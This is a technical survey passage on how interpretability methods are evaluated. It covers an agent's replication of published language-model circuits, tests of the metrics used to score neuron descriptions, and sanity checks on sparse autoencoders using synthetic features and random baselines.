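Researchers can test an agent without artificial networks by asking it to repeat a published analysis. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for six circuits in language models, each with 8 to 64 components. One is the IOI circuit, which completes a sentence with the right name. They used the role that the original researchers had assigned to each component as the ground truth.

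Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts for each task and a list of the circuit's components. It could inspect where attention heads attended, translate intermediate activations into predicted words, and replace activations with those from another input. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component before giving its final description. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published roles. For comparison, a "one-shot" version received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in a single step.

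Both versions came fairly close to the published analyses on many of the tasks, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot version. Haklay and colleagues then examined the failures and passes more closely and found reasons to distrust both kinds of result.

Some of the failures may not have been real, because the published answer was itself doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more than chance in a passage with dozens of tokens, so the label has some basis. But it describes the head's behavior in fewer than half of the cases, so an agent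 that gives a different description may be more accurate than the answer key. However, the original label was based on the IOI task, where the head could behave more regularly than on ordinary text.

The passes were doubtful because the language model may have memorized the answers. When asked directly about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Claude listed the circuit's attention heads by layer and number and gave the published role of each group without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the analysis. This would have been easy to miss because, while working on the task, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the circuit, didn't use the published terms in most of its descriptions, and still got some components wrong.

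Claude could also guess answers that it didn't seem to have memorized. For a task about which object is in which box, it proposed an algorithm close to the published one before seeing any data. There are a limited number of plausible ways to do such a task, and the judge chooses from only two to seven roles. Memorization and guessing both make a pass weaker evidence that the agent analyzed the network.

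To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results on the IOI task. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original,

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled,

for several values of α between 0 and 1. Performance changed little at lower levels of noise, but dropped sharply when α was above 0.7. If Claude had simply been reciting the published roles, the noise shouldn't have mattered, so memory can't explain all of its success.

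The good performance at lower levels is harder to interpret, because it could come from memory or from data that remained readable. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the correct name in every prompt. At α = 0.5, the name still gets at least 45%, while the shuffled half lands on a different token each time, so anyone who compares several prompts can see the pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the agent one head's results under another head's number. An agent that relies on memory would describe the head it was told about instead of the head that produced the results.

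HyVE leaves the two IOI models out of its tests because agents may have already seen them explained. Its other circuits come from little-known programs, for which this is less likely. FIND's functions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them, but researchers can use its code to generate new functions.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They measured the effect of swapping the weights of each pair of heads in a circuit, then checked whether heads an agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads from different groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and the published groups scored 0.21.

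On a task about acronyms, the best groups from either version of the system scored 0.30, while the published groups scored 0.16. This could mean that the published groups are imperfect, although the best of many runs tends to score high partly by luck. The score also measures only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly, describe all of them wrongly, and still get a perfect score.

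## Testing the scores that grade neuron descriptions

Scores for neuron descriptions, such as Bills and colleagues' correlation between predicted and real activations, can be misleading too. Researchers can test a score on a unit whose correct description they know by checking whether wrong descriptions score lower than the correct one.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures this way, including those used in 19 earlier studies. Nearly all of these studies compare two lists of numbers, though they look very different. The activation vector a lists how strongly the unit activated on each input. The concept vector c lists whether the described concept is present in each input, according to human raters, dataset labels or a model. For instance, many studies show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits, which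 in effect measures how many of those inputs contain the concept.

### A neuron that responds to pets

Suppose a neuron sees six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and activates only on the pets. Its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "pet" is the same, the one for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" contains only ones. Oikarinen and colleagues compare three measures:

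- recall, the share of the inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept
- precision, the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron
- intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

(Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept.)

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
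| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

If a neuron activates only on pictures of pets, the description "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates it. Of recall, precision and IoU, only IoU scores the correct description, "pet", above both. People who rate only the most activating pictures can't tell that "animal" is too broad, because they never see animals that don't activate the neuron, such as a bear.

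### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that work on any unit with a known concept:

1. Compute the measure from the unit's activations and the correct concept vector.
2. For the missing-labels test, change each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability 1/2. For the extra-labels test, change randomly chosen zeros to ones, so that the number of ones doubles on average.
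3. Compute the measure again with the altered vector.
4. Check whether it fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling the measure to run from 0 to 1.

A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests. For the pet neuron, the extra-labels test produces the vector for "animal", because doubling the three labels gives six, one for each picture.

The experiments covered eight settings, using two versions of GPT-2 and networks that classify objects, scenes and birds. In six settings, the correct label follows from the unit's role. For example, an output unit for "flamingo" should respond to flamingos. The other two settings used hidden units, for which the researchers took the label with the highest IoU as correct. This favors IoU in those two settings, but IoU also passed in five of the other six.

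The table gives the average share of units for which each measure fell. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and AUC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
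| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Mean activation with the concept minus mean without | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 88% | 60% |

Only the first five pass. In the missing-labels test, deleting labels at random doesn't change precision's expected value, so precision rises or falls by chance and drops for about half the units. The difference in mean activation has the same bias toward narrow descriptions, and variants of it were used to score both MAIA and SASC.

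Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so the team repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, replacing a real class with a broader or narrower one. The verdicts were all the same as before.

Most failures happen because the concepts are rare. Suppose a unit matches its concept perfectly and the concept occurs in a fraction γ of the inputs. Doubling the number of inputs labeled with the concept lowers accuracy by only γ, which is 0.001 for a typical ImageNet class. The same change lowers IoU from 1 to 1/2, however rare the concept is.

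A fall of 0.001 is still in the right direction, so whether accuracy passes depends partly on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.0001, accuracy counted as falling for 99.9% of the output units of one image classifier in the extra-labels test, up from 62%. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that for any cutoff, a rare enough concept would produce a smaller fall. They are right, and in practice a few mislabeled inputs could easily hide such a small difference. But the failure shows only that accuracy is too insensitive to penalize the wrong description by much.

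F1's average of 94% includes one poor result. On the output units of a scene classifier, it fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. This is probably an artifact of the testbed. The paper's formula implies that F1 falls on average when half the labels are deleted, but most of the experiments used only one random deletion per unit, which can raise F1 by chance. Suppose only 4 images count as active, all among the 100 that show the concept. F1 is then 8/104, or 0.08. If 50 labels remain after the deletion, including those for 3 of the 4 active images, F1 rises to 6/54, or 0.11.

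### Top-and-random samples

Correlation passes when computed over all inputs, but Bills and colleagues computed it on a small sample of strongly activating passages and random ones, and later work on sparse autoencoders often does the same. Asking a language model to predict activations on every input would take too much compute.

Oikarinen and colleagues simulated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, extra labels usually affect the score only if one of them is among the random inputs. The chance of this is about 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵, where γ is the fraction of all inputs that contain the concept. That gives 93% for a concept in a tenth of inputs, 22% for one in a hundredth and 2.5% for one in a thousandth. The score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of their simulations, close to these predictions.

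Huang and colleagues had already given an example of the same problem in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The original procedure used five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", all five random passages lack it 99.5% of the time, so the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

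They then checked 300 real descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that had all scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and recorded whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

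F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so this result is not as bad as it sounds. The test also counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high score meant the description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations, so some of the recall errors may come from weak activations that the description was never meant to cover. Weak activations can't explain the precision errors, because even a weak activation would have counted as a success.

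Oversampling strong activations is harmless if researchers correct for it by giving the other inputs more weight. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses such a correction, along with other cost-saving methods, to compute correlations from human ratings. It reports that the cost of its study fell from $108,000 to $720.

### A pass that proves little

Oikarinen and colleagues call passing their tests necessary but not sufficient, and one of the measures that pass shows why. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

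a · c / (|a| |c|).

For the pet neuron, the cosine similarity is 1 for "pet" and 0.71 for "animal". Adding 1 to every activation changes a to (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1). The similarity to "pet" is then 6/(√15 × √3), or 0.89, and the similarity to "animal" is 9/(√15 × √6), or 0.95. The wrong description now scores higher, although the neuron still responds most strongly to the same pictures and the next layer could subtract the constant. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts each vector's average first.

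The team confirmed this on a network with units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing color. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering is near 0. Adding 1 to the activations lowered cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04, and left every other measure's unchanged. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 99.07% and 0.93%, which doesn't match but describes the same collapse.)

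Cosine similarity would have failed the extra-labels test on the shifted pet neuron. It passed in the experiments because most of the tested units were output units, which stay close to zero on most inputs.

The same ranking exercise shows when a failure matters. Recall and F1 both scored 0.9989 when the possible descriptions were 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adding 400 broader categories and units for them lowered F1 to 0.88 and recall to 0.08. Recall is good enough for choosing among unrelated classes, but not when some candidates are too broad. Descriptions written by language models are often vague in this way. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of the descriptions from Bills and colleagues.

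None of these measures tests whether the network uses a unit. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. If a group of neurons carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions and scores had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept's words had a far larger effect. This last group is a positive control because it shows that the intervention could detect relevant neurons when they were selected.

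### Scoring without reading the description

A good scoring formula can still give a misleading score if the examples reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test called fuzzing. A language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes sparse autoencoder latents with their descriptions, stores many of these tests. The positive examples in them are 17 tokens long and usually centered on the strongest activation.

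Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. For 500 latents of GPT-2 small, the rule was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from code. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on where they were placed in the negative examples, was still right 96.9% of the time.

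A high score on these examples therefore isn't enough to show that a description is good, though this doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. They rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer, 16 for each of the two main models. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score alongside the model's, and checking that the model does worse with shuffled descriptions. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the real descriptions and 0.013 from shuffled ones. Its score there clearly depended on the descriptions, but a shuffled description is usually about something unrelated, which makes it easier to reject than one that is slightly too broad.

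Scores can also change from one sample to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) drew new random examples for the same latents and scored them again. On three of four common scores, the ten highest-scoring latents overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average scores hardly moved, so the problem is easy to miss. Even a consistent score can be wrong, since recall would give "animal" a perfect score for the pet neuron every time.

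### Gates and reported limits

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) applies similar checks to a method for finding the neurons that respond to a given piece of Python code. To find neurons that respond to "for" loops, the method takes each neuron's average activation at the word "for" in real loops and subtracts its average where the word has another role, such as in a comment. It then divides the difference by the neuron's ordinary variation.

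Wilam runs a fixed set of nine checks before using the results. The method has to pass two of them. One shuffles the labels that say which prompts contain a real loop, and the other compares two halves of the same set of prompts. There is nothing to find in either case, so the real result has to exceed the 95th percentile of these null results. On OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, all 31 constructs tested passed both checks, and the one closest to failing exceeded the threshold by a factor of about six.

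The other seven checks have no pass mark. Each measures how much the result depends on a factor such as prompt length or the surrounding code, and shows which claims must be limited as a result. For the "with" statement, for example, 55% of the neurons were sensitive to length, so Wilam advises against comparing results for that statement across prompts of different lengths.

The gates are based on the label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, but they are easier to pass. They shuffle the labels, which destroys all the information in them, while the original tests leave much of it intact. The "with" statement passed both gates even though its two sets of prompts also differed in their other code. When Wilam reweighted the prompts to remove this difference, only 77% of the selected neurons stayed the same, compared with at least 92% between two fresh sets of prompts. The gates could not have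 detected the problem, because shuffling the labels also mixes the surrounding code between the two sets.

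## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic features and random baselines

A description can predict a latent's activations perfectly even if the latent doesn't match anything the network represents. Tests of descriptions therefore can't show whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the right features. To test that, researchers have trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They have also compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that are partly random and with SAEs trained on a language model with random weights.

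### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Suppose a layer's activations form a vector x with n entries. SAEs assume that

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, m is much larger than n, and only a few of the strengths aⱼ are above zero for any given input. An SAE tries to recover this sum. Its encoder computes the latents' activations z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild x:

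z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the function σ turns most entries of z into zeros. In the original design, σ is a ReLU and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where λ sets the price of activating latents.

Later designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK does this for a whole batch of inputs at once, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs x several times, each time using a larger group of its latents.

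Training never compares the learned directions with the true ones, and wrong directions can have a lower loss. Suppose f₁ means "dog" and f₂, at a right angle to it, means "golden retriever". f₂ occurs only with f₁, and a text about a golden retriever gives x = f₁ + f₂. Two correct latents would each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along f₁ + f₂ reconstructs x equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

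### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. To create an activation vector, they switched each feature on with some probability, multiplied the active ones by random strengths around 1, and added the results. In one setting, every feature had the same probability, 20 in 3,200. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, because latents in language models differ greatly in how often they activate. About 20 features were active at a time in both settings. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and used about 20 per input, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

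A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This almost never happens by chance, because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1. The team also measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation vector. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached about 0.67 when all features were equally frequent and 0.71 when their frequencies were uneven, but they recovered few features.

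| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

In the first setting, TopK is a positive control. It found nearly every feature, so the data contained enough information to find them. The failure of the other three designs is therefore good evidence against the claim that those designs recover features whenever activations are sparse sums of features.

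It is less clear why they failed. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in choosing latents across a batch, which should suit these data slightly better because the number of active features varied between inputs (standard deviation about 4.5). The true features may be a good solution for BatchTopK that training didn't reach. Researchers could check this by training an SAE with TopK until it finds the features, then switching to BatchTopK. If the SAE keeps the features, the training or its settings are probably at fault. If it loses them, BatchTopK's objective seems to favor the wrong features.

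The second setting has no positive control, since no design found more than 43% of the features. Some features may have been too rare to learn, as about a third occur less than once in 10,000 inputs. TopK's result still shows that BatchTopK and JumpReLU missed many features they could have found.

Counting features also exaggerates how much the SAEs missed on a typical input, because they mostly found the frequent features. If the 43% of features that TopK found were exactly the most frequent ones, they would account for almost 99% of all feature activations. Under the same assumption, BatchTopK's 9% would account for about 60%, which is still a poor result.

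Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAEs that fail on independent features are unlikely to do better on the correlated features of a real network. This is the easy-case argument again, but features probably interfere with each other more in their testbed than in a language model. Two random directions in n dimensions have a similarity of about 1/√n, so k active features of strength 1 disturb the reading of any other feature by about √(k/n). The testbed has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which gives 0.45, nearly half the strength of an active feature. If 160 features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the figure would be 0.26. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma, but it is a reason not to assume that the synthetic case is easier.

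### Kinder and more realistic synthetic data

SAEs had done better on earlier synthetic tests. In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge drew random features in a similar way but allowed the features' activations to be correlated. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, provided they had enough latents and λ was in the right range. Korznikov and colleagues point out that such tests typically used only about twice as many latents as dimensions, whereas their own test used 32 times as many and SAEs in practice use 32 to 256 times as many.

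In 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs can also learn wrong features if they activate the wrong number of latents per input. That can't explain the failures on the 3,200 directions, where the SAEs activated the right number on average.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a later and larger testbed by the same two researchers, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The formula above gives an interference of about 0.21. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, like that of dogs and golden retrievers, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

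Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and computed its F1. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic-regression classifiers, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974. This positive control shows that a simple classifier, given labels, can detect nearly all of these features in the activations. It doesn't show that any method could discover the features without labels, or fit them into a quarter as many latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that too few latents push an SAE to mix features, but consider this part of the problem a good design should solve.

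They also tested Matching Pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of x not yet reconstructed. It had the highest explained variance but recovered features poorly. As they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. Together with the results on the 3,200 directions, this is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply an SAE has found the right features.

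The testbed is less informative about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active latents, the average of the highest similarities between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, had found that Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two teams measured recovery differently, and Korznikov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from their own synthetic experiment, so the rankings are weak evidence about the designs themselves.

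### Freezing part of the autoencoder

On real language models, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues used three of them besides explained variance:

- For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents per SAE and then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
- For sparse probing, a simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the activation of the single most relevant latent or the five most relevant. Guessing again scores 0.5.
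- For causal editing, latents that the model has active for "Tokyo" replace some of those for "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

To find out how much of these scores comes from what an SAE has learned, they trained versions with a random part that training could not freely change. In the Frozen Decoder, the latents' directions are random and stay fixed. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The Frozen Encoder fixes the encoder's directions instead, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

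The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
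| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The Frozen Decoder comes close in probing with one latent but is far behind in editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Picking the best baseline separately for each score makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

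The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn a great deal about the features, even though its latents must stay close to their random starting directions. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any feature at a right angle to that direction. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to a feature to be useful. The baseline's success in editing is therefore weak evidence that learning doesn't matter.

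They chose the limit of 0.8 because they had noticed that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting points early in training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that when SAEs are trained with little compute, their reconstruction can appear to have converged while directions learned from different random starts are hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries. An SAE with good reconstruction may therefore have learned few reproducible features, at least early in training.

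Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders. The encoder determines when a latent activates, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that, so the Frozen Encoder is the stricter baseline for these two scores. It does worse, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even so, it isn't a null model, because it is applied to the activations of a trained language model. If the model has learned to represent similar inputs in similar ways, inputs whose activations point strongly in the same random direction may well share a meaning.

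Editing scores need a different correction, because an SAE that changes nothing never alters the chosen fact but always preserves the others, so it scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder had zero explained variance and chance accuracy in probing, yet still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on Llama-3-8B and 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma. The baselines came close in these two settings mainly because the trained SAEs could barely edit anything either. On layer 12 of Gemma, where editing worked, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the score for changing nothing, and the Frozen Decoder scored 0.05 above it.

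A later version of the paper adds significance tests, which still favor the trained SAEs on many comparisons. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than every baseline and scored significantly higher on editing than every baseline except the Soft-Frozen Decoder. In probing with one latent, BatchTopK significantly beat two of the five baselines (the team tried some of them with two kinds of random directions) and JumpReLU beat four. The interpretability scores come from single runs and have no significance test.

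A baseline may still be worse even when the difference isn't significant. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. He calculated that two single scores for probing with one latent must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is slightly smaller than that, so one such comparison can't establish whether training helps.

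### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues left the SAE alone and randomized the language model. They used the Pythia family of models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer they studied. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training
- the trained model after they had replaced all its weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance in each weight matrix
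- the same, except that the model kept its trained input and output embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens.

They also needed a control in which descriptions should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of "the" got unrelated vectors. No description of the text could then predict a latent's activations.

A language model described 100 latents per SAE, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The trained and random models got similar scores in many settings, while the control stayed near chance. Chen found that a rule can solve some fuzzing tests without using the description, but that shortcut can't explain the two models' scores, because it should have raised the control's score too.

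Unlike the failing saliency maps in the similar test by Adebayo and colleagues, the latents themselves changed, and only their average score stayed the same. Heap and colleagues showed this with a measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to. If pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

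| Model | Interpretability score | Token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
| Control | Near chance | High |

In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract properties. In the random models, they mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the control's latents have high entropy but are meaningless. Used together, the two measures distinguish the trained models, the random models and the control.

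The high scores on random models are accurate in a narrow sense. If a latent activates only on "file", the description "the word 'file'" is correct whether or not the network has learned anything, so a high score doesn't show that the network has learned to represent files.

### How a random network keeps sparse structure

Heap and colleagues used a toy model to explain why a random network has interpretable latents at all. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of features, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

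Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The features' directions are now the columns of WD, but the same few features are active as before. An SAE can therefore find structure in the output that was already in the text, such as which token is present.

Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so the team also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs. Before the network, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to represent data built from sparse features than to represent Gaussian noise at the same explained variance. After the network, the difference was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely. GloVe word vectors also became easier to represent after passing through a random network. Random networks may thus create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

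Whether the structure is preserved or created matters to people who use SAEs, because preserved structure at least describes the text, while created structure describes neither the text nor anything the network has learned. The many latents that respond to single tokens look more like preserved structure.

### Earlier results and the replies

In two earlier comparisons, SAEs had given better results on trained networks than on random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues studied networks that play chess and Othello, where the position on the board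 provides a partial ground truth. SAEs captured the position better in trained networks than in random ones.

These results don't contradict Heap and colleagues' measurements. Bricken and colleagues read the latents, and Karvonen and colleagues compared them with known properties of the board, so both could notice differences that don't show up in an average interpretability score.

Several researchers who replied to Heap and colleagues accepted the data but blamed the scoring pipeline. A latent that responds to one token is the easiest kind to describe, and a good description of it scores as high as a good description of a latent that responds to an abstract idea. A random model can therefore get a high average from trivial latents. The low token entropy of random models' latents supports this explanation, but doesn't prove that it explains the whole effect. A direct test would compare latents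 of similar entropy from trained and random models. If the replies are right, then among latents that respond to many different tokens, those from trained models should score clearly higher.

The reply defends SAEs but undermines a common argument for them. If easy latents can produce a high average, researchers can't cite one as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned.

### From the method to its metrics

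Both teams changed their conclusions between versions. Heap and colleagues first wrote that their results suggest SAEs "provide limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". The ICLR 2026 version has a new title about metrics instead of SAEs. It concludes that high average scores are not sufficient evidence of learned features, and denies that SAEs on trained models fail to find any.

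In the first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics can't establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The first abstract also gave a general result that SAEs recover only 9% of the true features, which the new abstract limits to three of four SAE designs.

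For random transformers, the revised conclusion is clearly better. The SAEs returned different latents for trained and random models, but the average score did not reflect the difference, which is a fault of the score or of how people interpret it.

The frozen baseline results are also mainly evidence against the metrics, though weaker evidence. If a trained SAE only ties with a frozen one, it may have learned little, or the score may not measure what it learned. Chanin checked for the second problem by testing several scores on synthetic data, where he could compute how well each SAE had recovered the features. One popular score, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better. With one latent, its accuracy on single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the similarity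 between true and learned directions. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though that similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Probing with many latents can therefore hide large differences between SAEs. This effect doesn't explain the near tie between 0.69 and 0.72, since those scores came from probing with one latent and were far below the maximum. Chanin could not check interpretability or editing this way, because both need real language.

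Objecting to probing accuracy as a metric also doesn't help when the goal is a single latent that detects a concept, because probing accuracy measures that directly. Training improved it little. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers that can use many latents and similarly found that adding SAEs to simpler methods did not produce consistently better classifiers, even with scarce data or noisy labels.

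In the synthetic tests, by contrast, the score directly measures recovery of the true features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, as trained, failed when the features were equally frequent, and better metrics wouldn't change that. This doesn't show that all SAEs fail, since TopK succeeded on the same data.

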